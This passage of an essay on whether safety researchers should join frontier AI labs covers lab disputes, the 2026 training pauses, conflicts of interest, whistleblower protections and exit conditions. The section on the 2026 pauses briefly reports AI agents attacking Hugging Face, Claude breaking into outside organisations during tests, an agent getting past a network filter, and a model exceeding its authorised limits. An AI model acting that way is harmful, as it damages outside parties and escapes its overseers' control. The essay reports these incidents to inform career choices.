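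Feldman, Foulds and Pan (2025) recount in *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* that a Google manager insisted that Google researchers retract a paper they wanted to publish or take their names off it. Gebru, one of the researchers, asked for an explanation and said she would resign later if she didn't get one. Google declined and accepted her resignation with immediate effect, which she describes as a firing. About two months later, it dismissed her co-author Mitchell, citing its code of conduct and security concerns. Feldman and colleagues suspect that the company went looking for a reason to dismiss Mitchell.

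Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said the paper ignored too much relevant work. He may have been partly right, but the paper passed peer review and came out in 2021, with Mitchell listed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". The dispute probably brought it many more readers.

Gebru pressured Google mainly by threatening to resign, and Google evidently thought it could do without her. The Guardian reported that more than a thousand Google employees condemned her dismissal, but the company didn't reverse it. The two researchers failed to change Google's mind about the paper, though they reached the public.

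### A fifth of the computing power

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike had a much stronger position at OpenAI. In July 2023 the company announced a Superalignment team, led by the two of them, to work out how to control AI systems far more capable than people. OpenAI publicly promised to give the team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, over the next four years. Sutskever was also a co-founder, the chief scientist and a member of the board.

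Both men left in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported soon afterwards, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and had never supplied the share it promised. OpenAI spread the remaining members across other teams.

Leike was a party to the dispute, but he complained about something that OpenAI could measure and could have published. The promise was also less generous than it sounded. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 supply would be only 2.5% of the total three years later, so OpenAI could have kept its word and still given safety a shrinking share.

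In December 2023 the team published research on using weak models to supervise stronger ones, the problem on which Anthropic later tested its automated researchers. So even a team that loses the argument inside its company can leave behind methods that others use. But the team's leaders did not get the resources they wanted for their particular programme of work, despite a public promise and a seat on the board.

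### When the staff won

Sutskever's seat on the board had already given him a chance to change the company's direction. In November 2023 he and other board members dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. According to Feldman and colleagues, press reports at the time said that board members had raised concerns about how fast Altman was commercialising the company's technology despite the risks. Then 91% of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated Altman. Sutskever signed it too, and the board reinstated Altman.

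The staff clearly influenced this decision. The board had refused to take Altman back, but it gave way after employees threatened to leave. Even here the employees had help, because investors also wanted Altman back and Microsoft made the threat believable by offering to hire anyone who left.

The employees' possible motives included loyalty, fear for their jobs and anger at a board that had barely explained itself. They also had a financial motive, because the crisis endangered a planned sale of their shares. The case complicates the hope that organised employees will make AI companies more careful, because employees can use a threat to resign to push a company in any direction, and most of those at OpenAI wanted Altman back.

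### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic used to have a rule that could have given its safety staff some power without a mass resignation. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, it promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. After it rewrote the policy in February 2026, Semafor and the newsletter Transformer both reported that it had dropped this promise and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

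The change to Anthropic's policy left its safety staff with less leverage, whoever wanted it. An evaluator who found the safeguards inadequate could previously tell her managers that the company's own rules required a pause, but now she may have to persuade them that a pause is worth losing ground to a rival. The change doesn't prove that the safety staff fought for the promise and lost, since some may have supported it for fear of giving the lead to a careless rival.

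Joe Carlsmith had noticed smaller changes before he joined. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he mentions complaints that the company had trained a more dangerous class of model without first defining the warning signs it had promised to define, and that it had narrowed its security rules to exclude theft by employees who already had access to a model's weights. He hadn't studied these changes closely and thought they might have been reasonable. But he still took them as a sign that voluntary policies are a limited safeguard, particularly as competition increases, and the rewrite three months later supports his view.

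### The employees' letter

The best-known attempt by staff to slow the industry came in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. More than 1,100 employees of AI and technology companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports that they urged the US government to slow AI development so that safety and security measures could catch up. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter.

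The endorsements are encouraging, because companies don't usually support employees who ask the government to restrain their employer. But they are weak evidence that employees pressured the companies. The signatories wanted the government to act, and a company could support that request without slowing down. If Anthropic's and OpenAI's leaders already agreed with the letter, the signatories didn't have to persuade them.

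Its title may have had some effect. In September Amodei called his own essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman agreed in almost the same words. Perhaps the employees gave their chief executives the phrase and made them more willing to use it. Or the employees may have learned to think this way from Amodei, who has talked about the dangers of racing for years.

### The pauses of 2026

Companies did more than endorse letters that year. They also stopped some of their own work.

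| Month | What the company did | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI announced a two-week halt to some training of its latest models | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and employees had published their letter |
| August | Anthropic said it had suspended its riskier training exercises for several weeks | It had found that Claude broke into outside organisations during tests |
| September | OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models with tools | An agent in training had got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot |
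| September | OpenAI shelved the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model | The model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests |
| November | Anthropic put off training its next flagship model by at least six weeks | It had just sold shares to the public, and the Democrats had won the midterm elections |

Each of the first three pauses followed an incident. A company whose software has broken into somebody else's computers has to act, whatever its safety staff think, because it faces lawsuits, nervous customers and questions from politicians. So we can't credit the staff with the decision to act.

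Safety staff may still have affected what the companies did. After an incident like this, managers could fix the particular fault and carry on, or they could stop training until they had better safeguards. They are more likely to stop if people they trust can explain what went wrong and what to fix before resuming. A pause may therefore require both an incident and a competent safety team. To judge the team's influence, outsiders would need to know what the managers would have done without it, and they can't learn that from press releases.

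GPT-6.1 Astra is a better example of safety staff changing the company. The Wall Street Journal reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the model after internal tests. On 18 November, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia, OpenAI confirmed the delay and said it had needed more time to bring the model up to its own safety standards. People at OpenAI designed and ran those tests, and without that work the managers might not have known about the problem until after the release.

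OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait. Customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions, and after the summer's events a second attack could have been ruinous. The tests therefore influenced the company in a case where caution also served its own interests. Withholding a model that was safe for its customers but dangerous to everyone else would have been stronger evidence that safety staff change the company.

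### Was the November delay different?

Anthropic's delay is the hardest to attribute to an accident, because Amodei wrote on 30 November that no safety incident had caused it. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), he said Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models required a higher standard of alignment and safety than the company had reached. It moved pretraining from November to January, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by then. Dozens of engineers had already moved from capability work to safety, monitoring and related teams, and Anthropic was transferring more than 100 others.

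If the transfers last, they matter more than the six-week pause, because they change what the company's best people work on. Amodei acknowledged in the notes to his essay that smaller research projects were continuing during the pause and would recover some of the lost time.

Some employees wanted a delay. In November the news site Axios described arguments inside OpenAI and Anthropic, citing more than two dozen sources familiar with them. According to Inc. Russia's summary of the report, staff doubted that the companies could safely release the most powerful models they were using internally. Some researchers thought their leaders underestimated the danger, and some wanted to stop training stronger systems. Anthropic answered that keeping a model from the public doesn't make it safe, and that the company was willing to slow down even at a commercial cost.

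A week later the company announced that it was doing so. The news report can't have changed its mind, because dozens of engineers had already moved by then. The arguments Axios described may have started much earlier and could have contributed to the decision, but the public record doesn't show how much.

There are other good explanations. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* notes that the Democrats' sweeping victories and growing public worry had made a safety law more likely. A company that expects regulation has reasons to look responsible and to help write the rules. In the same essay, Amodei asked Congress to let the government halt dangerous models, and to make every developer wait 60 to 90 days before using its latest model to train the next one. Such laws would also remove much of the disadvantage of being more careful than competitors. Investors don't seem to have punished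 him for the delay. Anthropic's shares rose more than 10% that day, though they were recovering from a fall the week before.

OpenAI followed within hours. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how far superintelligence should exceed human ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had earlier proposed that the big developers agree on a level of capability beyond which further progress would require extra guarantees. This might be an example of a researcher's idea reaching the top of the company, although a chief scientist is already near the top.

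Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of the industry, takes a bleaker view in *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking* (2026). He thinks political failure has left release decisions to chief executives with "enormous financial conflicts of interest". He is right about who decides, since the companies chose every pause in the table and could end it when they liked. The staff seem to have contributed evidence of danger and a plan for responding to it, which their managers used once they had other reasons to be careful. This contribution may be very valuable, but it is less than many applicants hope for.

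### What ethics workers told an interviewer

Famous cases are a poor sample, since people hear about the researcher who left in anger and the company that announced a good decision. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) studied what happens on ordinary days. They interviewed 25 people for 30 to 70 minutes each, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. Four worked in machine learning without an ethics role and gave the view from outside ethics work. The researchers also spent about 40 hours in 2022 at talks, conferences and online events on AI ethics.

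The ethics workers mostly found their colleagues friendly but lacked authority. Product managers controlled the time and money and had launch dates to meet. They often consulted the ethics team only after training a model, when changes were expensive. One former ethics worker said that sometimes no vice-president would back the team if it got in the way of a launch.

Companies also judged people by numbers such as revenue or monthly users. An intern called James (all names are pseudonyms) had to look for proof that his company would lose more money by leaving its platform alone than by slowing it down. He never saw anyone find such proof. The company also kept reorganising its teams, so he had three bosses in three months, lost contacts and repeated work others had already tried.

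Ali and colleagues call the result "decoupling", meaning that a company's public policies, daily practice and results diverge. Ethics workers tried to close the gap through charm and persuasion. One of them, Kate, rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and told teams she was there to help them make a better product. This often worked. But someone who argues only that ethics is good for the product has no argument when it isn't, and those cases matter most in the AI safety debate.

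People who objected loudly also took personal risks, which interviewees thought were greater for colleagues from marginalised backgrounds. Several mentioned Gebru. Dave, who had started the ethics work at his previous company, left because he expected to have to tell a team to cancel a launch without any protection for himself.

A few interviewees described a better system, in which their companies required an assessment at the start of each project and a committee had to approve sensitive ones. Most people who had worked under such a system liked it because managers in a hurry could no longer skip the scrutiny. The tests that delayed GPT-6.1 Astra seem closer to this system than to Kate's diplomacy.

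The study has limits. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people, and many refused, some because of confidentiality agreements. Those who agreed may have been more frustrated than those who refused, or freer to talk. They mostly worked on problems like bias, at companies with at least 6,000 employees, before the chatbot boom. An alignment researcher might have more influence at a smaller company whose chief executive fears that AI could cause human extinction.

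Twenty-five interviews also cannot show how often ethics workers succeed. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors reported making recommendations that nobody implemented. They also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology firms, and only one of the six who replied had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. Six acquaintances prove little, but a team is unlikely to be influencing product managers who have never heard of it.

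### How a company's views can spread without changing anyone's mind

A company can end up with staff who agree with it even if it never persuades anybody. Suppose a safety department has 50 people who think the company is reckless and 50 who don't. Each year, 30% of the first group and 10% of the second leave. After three years, about 17 of the first group and 36 of the second remain, so the critics have gone from half of the department to a third even though nobody has changed their mind.

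Hiring also makes a company's staff more optimistic as a group, since people who think the company is a menace are less likely to apply. If a survey found that Anthropic's staff were more optimistic than outside researchers, that wouldn't show that working there had changed their views. To find out, somebody would have to record people's opinions before they joined and keep surveying them for years, even if they left.

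The reason a department has lost its critics may hardly matter for the company's future, because the department will object less often either way. But it matters a good deal to an applicant, who wants to know what will happen to her own judgement.

Much of what people say about this is guesswork. In one online argument, a campaigner for a pause in AI development predicted that at most one in ten researchers who join a developer to make it safer would keep that purpose. She had once looked into whether people who care about wild animals should work in American government agencies, and concluded that such jobs change the employee more than the agency. Someone replied that many idealists who went into finance to earn money for charity had stayed committed, but admitted to having no data. Finance may also test people's commitment less than AI development does, since banks don't expect employees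 to believe that their work will save the world.

Carlsmith takes seriously the danger that working at an AI company will change safety researchers' views. He describes people as quite permeable to the views around them and says that such a company may be an echo chamber. Before he joined Anthropic, he had heard complaints that its staff were overconfident about how far the company would put safety ahead of commercial incentives. He couldn't tell from the outside whether this was true.

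### Salary and shares

Money makes it harder to judge one's employer fairly. A researcher who owns $2 million of her company's shares would lose $200,000 if she recommended a delay that lowered the share price by a tenth. Even without a bribe or threat, that prospect can make the arguments for releasing the model seem slightly more convincing to her than they otherwise would.

There is good experimental evidence for this kind of bias, although not from AI companies. In a 1995 study, the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein and their colleagues gave pairs of people the same documents from a lawsuit over a road accident. One person played the injured plaintiff and the other the defendant. Each guessed how much a judge would award, then the pair tried to agree on a settlement. Plaintiffs tended to guess higher than defendants, even though accurate guesses earned a bonus. Among pairs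 who knew their roles before reading the documents, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of pairs who learned their roles afterwards.

This suggests that a researcher should work out what she thinks before she takes the job, as Carlsmith did when he published most of his main views on AI risk. Doing so can only partly protect her judgment, because she will keep reading new evidence for years while knowing that she works for the company.

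Carlsmith has also tried to arrange his finances so that he would be comfortable if he left Anthropic or its shares lost their value. He notes that he wasn't neutral before, because he already owned shares in public companies that would gain from AI. But he thinks the conflict is more direct for someone who helps make a company's safety decisions, because she can affect the value of her own shares. Anthropic's staff can now follow that value through a public share price.

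### Philosophers at AI companies

Carlsmith is one of several philosophers who now work for frontier developers, along with Amanda Askell, also at Anthropic, and Iason Gabriel at Google DeepMind. Others do contract work or accept grants. In July 2026 the philosophers Cailin O'Connor and Craig Callender published an open letter asking philosophy journals to make authors disclose such ties. In UC Irvine's *Philosophers call for their journals to require conflict of interest disclosures* (2026), O'Connor said that connections between industry and philosophy had grown greatly in the past five years and could become a slippery slope. The letter's text in Leiter Reports (2026) describes ties to companies that make AI products as especially common.

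In *Time for Philosophy’s COI Policies to Grow Up* (2026), O'Connor and Callender worry even about honest philosophers, because tobacco companies learned that they could influence a field without corrupting anyone in it. A soda company can fund sound research on exercise, and people will then hear more about exercise and less about sugar. Similarly, an AI company could hire philosophers who are already interested in the questions it favours. The field would then shift towards those questions even if every philosopher it hired were sincere.

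About 170 people had signed by the time O'Connor and Callender's article appeared. Daniel Greco, a philosopher who does contract work for an AI company, did not object to disclosure but asked whether they would later want journals to refuse papers by people like him. Callender replied that they were asking only for transparency, though he personally thought cutting ties was right in special cases such as tobacco.

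Victor Kumar's *Philosophy's Alignment Problem* (2026) also accepts disclosure but argues that the larger bias is against AI, because philosophers publish more easily when they find something wrong with it and because it threatens their teaching and status. In his view, a few enthusiasts with industry money make the literature slightly less lopsided. (He says he has taken none himself, and discloses a grant from the John Templeton Foundation.) Callender answered that a minority can do great damage. Most of the money behind the research linking smoking to cancer came from public and nonprofit sources, and a handful of scientists still greatly increased public doubt about climate change.

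Both biases could be real. Kumar gives good reasons to distrust academic critics of AI as well, but a university lecturer who exaggerates the harm of chatbots can't release a dangerous model. A philosopher who helps a developer decide how its model should behave can do more harm by being wrong, so it seems reasonable to hold her to a higher standard.

The harshest critic, Mich Ciurria, calls philosophers who serve the powerful "sell-outs" in *From Bioethics to AI Ethics* (2026). She thinks companies typically hire ethicists to approve whatever they were going to do anyway, and fire those who point out major risks. Her evidence for the firings is two people at one company, Gebru and Mitchell. Carlsmith is a counterexample to the strong form of her claim, since he wrote that Anthropic has a serious chance of playing an important part in human extinction, showed the post to its communications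 staff before publishing it, and still started work there. But a company may let its philosophers criticise it in public and still ignore them when it decides what to build, and Ciurria could fairly ask for an example of a product that one of them stopped.

Disclosure would help readers more than it would help the philosopher. Readers would know to look for objections she left out, but she still wouldn't know which ones she has stopped noticing.

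### Should she promise never to be persuaded?

Carlsmith plans to keep in touch with people who hold other views while he works at Anthropic. But he won't try to protect himself from the company's influence by deciding in advance never to move closer to his colleagues' opinions, because he doesn't think he has strong enough reason to mistrust his future conclusions.

Carlsmith seems right to refuse. He took the job partly to see how a frontier developer works, and there would be little point in looking if he had already decided what he could learn. The staff might know something that outsiders don't. But his reply leaves open how far people should trust a change of mind that their surroundings would encourage whether or not it was correct.

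Suppose a safety researcher starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that her company's plan is sound. If it is sound, there is a 90% chance that a few years at the company will convince her. If it isn't, there is still a 60% chance that her colleagues, pay and perks will convince her. If she is convinced, she should put the chance that the plan is sound at 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%, but she will feel much surer than that.

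If she had studied the same plan at a university, where a sound plan would convince her 80% of the time and a bad one only 20%, being convinced should have raised her estimate to 80%. So she only needs to discount her change of mind, not ignore it. This is hard because she has to estimate the influence of her surroundings while still in them. Friends outside the industry who knew what she used to think could help.

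On the same numbers, an insider's continued doubt is stronger evidence than an insider's reassurance. If the researcher is still unconvinced after those years, the chance that the plan is sound falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4), or 20%. For that reason, the employees who signed the July letter, and the researchers who told Axios they wanted training to stop, deserve more attention than colleagues who say that everything is under control. Some of them may have arrived with these fears and been closed to persuasion, which would make their alarm less informative. But many of them also stand to lose money if their companies slow down, which makes their alarm more credible. Outsiders can learn from these employees only if the employees are free to speak.

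## On what terms could someone join or stay, and when should they leave?

How freely an employee can speak depends mostly on what she agreed to before her first day and how much she would lose by leaving. She has the best chance of settling both before she signs the offer, because the company wants to hire her and she hasn't yet got used to the salary or grown fond of the people she might have to criticise.

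### What to settle before signing

A researcher who is joining because a particular kind of safety work would lower the risk should first find out who could move her to other work and whether she could refuse. She should ask for a written description of the role, because a manager's assurance may not hold after the next reorganisation.

In its 2023 review of these jobs, 80,000 Hours listed work to avoid unless the applicant felt "awesome" about the company being a force for good. The list included making the training of very large models more efficient, as well as marketing, commercial and fundraising jobs, which tend to add to the hype. The revised guide of August 2024 is more cautious about both capability work and joining to change a company's culture.

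In its 2023 review, 80,000 Hours gave a lot of weight to career capital, meaning the skills, contacts and reputation that help someone do more later. It thought that for people early in their careers, this probably mattered more than what they would achieve directly in the job. But 80,000 Hours also counts character as career capital, and some of the experts it consulted said people should always assume that their workplace will affect them psychologically. A researcher might come to care less about safety because her colleagues do, without hearing any argument she would have accepted before she joined.

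The review suggested spending time with safety researchers elsewhere, and it advised people who are unusually sensitive to incentives and social pressure not to join at all. This is sensible, but people who are easily swayed may not realize that they are, so an applicant should ask a frank friend. Career capital is also worth building only if there will be time to use it. Someone who expects dangerous systems within three years can't sensibly spend two of those years preparing, unless she has a definite plan to take what she learns somewhere else, such as a government institute.

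Money is the easiest term to plan for. 80,000 Hours recommends saving enough to cover at least 6 to 12 months without work. For someone who spends $10,000 a month, that is $60,000 to $120,000, which she could save fairly quickly on a frontier developer's salary if she doesn't raise her spending to match her colleagues'. She shouldn't count unvested shares, which she would lose by leaving.

Before Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic, he and the company agreed that he would get its approval for public writing about his work there, such as the document on Claude's character. He can write freely about everything else, including AI, as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He also keeps Anthropic's communications staff informally updated on what he plans to write about AI. If he can't do roughly the public writing he wants to, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave.

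The agreement leaves him a lot of freedom, but the exception covers the subject he will know best. If Anthropic ignored his advice about Claude's character, he would need the company's approval to publish an essay saying so. He also expects informal pressure, confidentiality and lack of time to limit what he says publicly. A lesser-known applicant would have less bargaining power, but she could still ask for written confirmation that she may state her views on AI risk and regulation publicly. If the company refuses, she has learned something important about it before giving up her old job.

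### The papers OpenAI gave to people who left

An applicant should also ask to see what the company expects people to sign when they leave. Saunders spent three years on OpenAI's Alignment and Superalignment teams and resigned in February 2024. He had planned to leave mostly quietly, to avoid causing trouble for colleagues who thought it was worth staying. Then he received a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. People who broke it stood to lose vested shares worth millions of dollars. He also says OpenAI kept these agreements secret from current staff and refused to negotiate.

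His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, to keep his right to criticise the company, according to El Observador's *La lista de investigadores que dejaron OpenAI y Anthropic con advertencias públicas* (2026). In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the agreements in Vox. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to people's shares. OpenAI promised not to take back anyone's vested shares and released most former employees from the agreements. Saunders points out that it did so only after the story came out and people inside and outside the company had pressured it.

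He also saw that such agreements could weaken a safety team whose members had no plans to leave. OpenAI had a Safety Advisory Group to advise on whether a model was safe enough to release. The company could have dismissed a member who dissented, then used her shares to pressure her into a promise that would have stopped her from telling the public or the government why she was dismissed. An adviser who knew this might have been less willing to dissent.

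In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to give up non-disparagement agreements and to let staff go public about serious risks if no adequate confidential channel existed. Anthropic, which had also put non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements, said in July that it wouldn't enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. An applicant should still ask for a contract term that lets her keep her vested shares without signing anything further.

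### What the law protects

Saunders wanted a law to protect employees who warn of critical harms from AI even if the company has broken no law and nobody has yet been hurt. He supported California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. A year later Newsom signed a milder bill, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026.

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish these employees for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of SB 53, and it may not use a contract to stop them. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.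 A breach could be, for example, a materially misleading statement by the developer about catastrophic risk. The largest developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and share the reports with their directors every quarter.

An evaluator would almost certainly qualify for SB 53's whistleblower protections. A pretraining engineer probably wouldn't, though she may know more about what the next model can do. An older California law covers the engineer if she reports something she reasonably believes to be illegal. SB 53 doesn't protect an employee who goes to a journalist or posts on social media.

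Federal law offers less protection. It doesn't regulate AI models, as The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) notes, so there are few federal safety rules whose violation an employee could report. Employees of listed companies are protected when they report fraud against shareholders, which might cover someone at a listed AI company who reports that it misled investors about safety. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act that would cover contractors as well as employees. It would protect people who report a failure to respond to a substantial danger from AI, even if the company had broken no law. Anyone hoping to rely on it would need to check with a lawyer whether Congress has passed it.

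### Speaking up without leaving

An employee who thinks her company is doing something dangerous has roughly five choices.

| Choice | What other people learn | What she risks |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | Nothing, and they may assume she approves | Getting used to what she once opposed |
| Dissent inside | Managers and colleagues hear her reasons | Some goodwill |
| Dissent in public while employed | Outsiders learn that an insider disagrees | Her managers' trust |
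| Blow the whistle | Authorities or the public get facts the company hid | Her career, and perhaps a lawsuit |
| Resign | Very little, unless she explains why | Her salary, unvested shares and access |

A researcher can argue her case internally, go public and resign, but the order matters. If she argues internally first, she can say so when she goes public. She also has to do it before she resigns, because afterward she can no longer argue her case at meetings. 80,000 Hours thinks criticism is usually far more powerful when it comes from a high performer, and that staff should spend almost all their working time doing their jobs well.

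People disagree most about public dissent. Bagiński and Buteau's 2025 post, *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, addresses people who joined AI companies to make them safer but would prefer a ban on AGI to the current race. It urges them to say so publicly, to press their companies to let staff say it without punishment, and to announce it if a company refuses. Bagiński and Buteau argue that silence hides how many insiders agree with one another and leaves each of them more open to the company's influence. They also argue that it gives people who join for other reasons an excuse, since anyone can claim to have private fears.

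A safety researcher at Google DeepMind replied that a few more people speaking out would add little. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped invent the technology, had already warned the world, and most safety staff have no public profile. The researcher also didn't think a ban was politically possible. Going public might lead senior managers to see safety staff as radical troublemakers, which would make it harder to influence the managers' decisions. The researcher thought a memo or a post in a busy internal channel would achieve more.

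A critic of the companies answered that politicians look to insiders for signs of whether the danger is real. They learn much more from an employee who says she wishes someone would stop everyone, including her own company, than from hearing that the technology carries risks. The critic thought that a dozen respected people at one company could make it easier for their colleagues to speak, and that a researcher could mention her view in passing at the start of a podcast. If the company then stopped her giving interviews, the critic thought she would have good reason to resign and tell people why.

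The DeepMind researcher expected a company to do roughly that, and didn't think it would show that the company was reckless. Press officers at any large firm try to avoid embarrassing headlines, and they don't decide how to train models. That is a fair point about the company's motives, but a listener who hears only cheerful technical talk will be misled whatever the press office intended.

A former OpenAI employee in the same discussion recalled being afraid to speak even when roughly indifferent about leaving, and suggested looking for statements that would make the company look clearly unjust if it fired someone for making them. An employee can make such statements with less fear, because being fired for them would help her cause.

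Later events have weakened the claim that more voices add little. The DeepMind researcher would have been shocked if more than 50 employees had publicly asked everyone, including their own companies, to stop. In July 2026 over a thousand signed "Pacing the Frontier", which asked for less than that but shows how people without a public profile can be heard if they speak together. Speaking out is also harder at some companies than at others. An Anthropic employee who favours a worldwide moratorium reported saying so regularly at work without much social penalty, but didn't expect the same elsewhere.

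### Three resignations in 2026

Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic on 9 February. Landymore reports in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* that Sharma had been at the company since 2023 and had led its Safeguards Research Team since it formed in early 2025. He had studied why models flatter their users and developed defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. His letter warned that the world was "in peril" from several connected crises, of which AI was only one. He wrote that he and his colleagues constantly faced pressure to set aside what matters most. El Observador notes that he gave no concrete examples, so readers could not tell from the letter whether Anthropic had done anything wrong.

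Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same day and gave much more specific reasons. An economist and poet, she had spent two years there helping to shape how the company built and priced its models, as well as some early safety policies. She resigned as OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, and explained why in The New York Times. She didn't object to all advertising, but people had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, marriages and religious beliefs, and she feared that a company that depended on advertising would come under growing pressure to use that information to manipulate them. She also proposed other ways to pay for the service and independent control over users' data. Her reasons didn't concern human extinction, but they were clear enough for OpenAI to answer and for readers to judge.

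Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September attracted far more attention. Coxon, 27, had spent three years on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he chose because he thought it more cautious. His job had been to make models more capable. According to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026), he moved to safety research only a week before he resigned, though Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* groups him with "safety-focused researchers" who had left.

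He said OpenAI's staff hadn't absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic's understood it well but were "locked in a race to get there first", Nolan reports. He considered Anthropic's efforts genuine but didn't think any company could responsibly build AI that surpasses humans without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. He suggested that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).

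The headline of Axios' *Scoop* (2026) calls him a whistleblower, which is misleading. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He feared that it would have to cut corners later. Fortune (2026) ran a commentary that wanted more information from him, and "receipts". That is a reasonable thing to ask of someone who alleges a cover-up, but Coxon was giving his opinion of a race that everyone could see. He had only been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares there would have vested, which makes it hard to accuse him of advertising the company. (He still owned shares in OpenAI.)

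Several people who agreed with Coxon stayed in their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right about the danger. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. The head of Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team added that the company's more senior employees were more worried. At OpenAI, Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents, put the risk at 70% without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown, according to The Free Press Journal.

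An alignment researcher can consistently share Coxon's fears and keep working at the company he left, because the effect of leaving depends on the job. A pretraining researcher who thinks the race is reckless slows it slightly by leaving, unless someone equally good replaces him. An alignment researcher who leaves may take away some of the little protection there is. Coxon's departure drew public attention to the danger, and the people who stayed made it much harder to dismiss him as a disgruntled junior employee.

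### Rotblat and the petitioners

Saunders used to wonder what he would have done as a nuclear physicist in the 1940s. He hoped he would have acted like Joseph Rotblat, or else like the scientists who stayed and petitioned.

Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project in early 1944 because he feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb first. Late that year he learned that the Germans had given up trying to build one, and he asked to leave. In his 1985 essay *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he recalled asking colleagues why they stayed. Many were curious to see whether the bomb would work. Others thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some agreed with him but feared for their careers. As he told it, the security service had suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union, and he had to promise not to discuss his reasons with his colleagues, so his resignation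 had almost no effect on them.

In July 1945 Leo Szilárd and 69 others at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless he had made the surrender terms public and Japan had refused them. Scientists at Oak Ridge signed a similar one. The Chicago petition never reached Truman, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, responded by looking for evidence that Szilárd had broken the law.

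Neither Rotblat nor the petitioners prevented the bombing of Hiroshima. Rotblat at least stopped contributing when his reason for joining disappeared, and he spent much of his life campaigning for disarmament, for which he shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize. The petitioners kept working on the bomb while asking for restraint, but they asked late and through officials who could block them. After the war, when scientists could speak publicly, their campaign helped put American atomic energy under civilian control. AI researchers can already speak publicly while the technology is still being built.

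### Saunders's principles and exit conditions

Saunders drew his lessons together in *Principles for the AGI Race* (2024). He distrusts case-by-case calculation because a person's picture of the world may be wrong and her thinking corrupt, so he looks for rules that would limit the damage if she were mistaken. Two of his eight principles are that people making dangerous decisions should seek the broadest legitimate authority they can, and that they shouldn't impose serious risks on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit. He thinks benefits ten times as large as the risks might be enough, but not benefits only 10% larger.

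Four more concern racing. A company that races should write down when it would stop, check how close its rivals really are, ask how bad it would be if they won, and seriously try alternatives such as negotiation. The seventh is to avoid giving power to people nobody can hold to account.

Under the eighth, people should notice when they can no longer live up to their own principles. The warning signs include having information withheld from them, seeing bad decisions go uncorrected, and not trusting the people in charge. Saunders thinks leaving is then the safest default.

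Leaving also has a drawback, as his own experience illustrates. When OpenAI was drafting its rules on dangerous models, he and several others argued that it should promise not to release a model in its High or Critical risk categories unless it could reduce the risk before release. The company agreed. By the time he wrote his principles, many or all of the people who had spoken up had left. Two years later, in August 2026, OpenAI said it could no longer rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, as Nairametrics reports. The people who had left could have been useful in the discussions that followed.

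His warning signs are also hard to use, because almost any large organisation shows some of them some of the time. A new employee never knows everything, and every employee sees some bad decisions. Saunders asks companies to write down when they would stop racing, and an employee can similarly write down exit conditions for her job. Each should describe an event she could recognise, what she will do if it happens, and by when. "I will leave if the company stops caring about safety" is nearly useless, because someone whose standards are slipping will never notice that it has come true.

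Carlsmith refused to promise that he would never move closer to his colleagues' views. A researcher can set exit conditions without making that promise, because the conditions concern what the company does and she can still change her mind about everything else. She can even revise the conditions, as long as she does it before one is met and tells somebody outside the company why.

### One offer, three conditions

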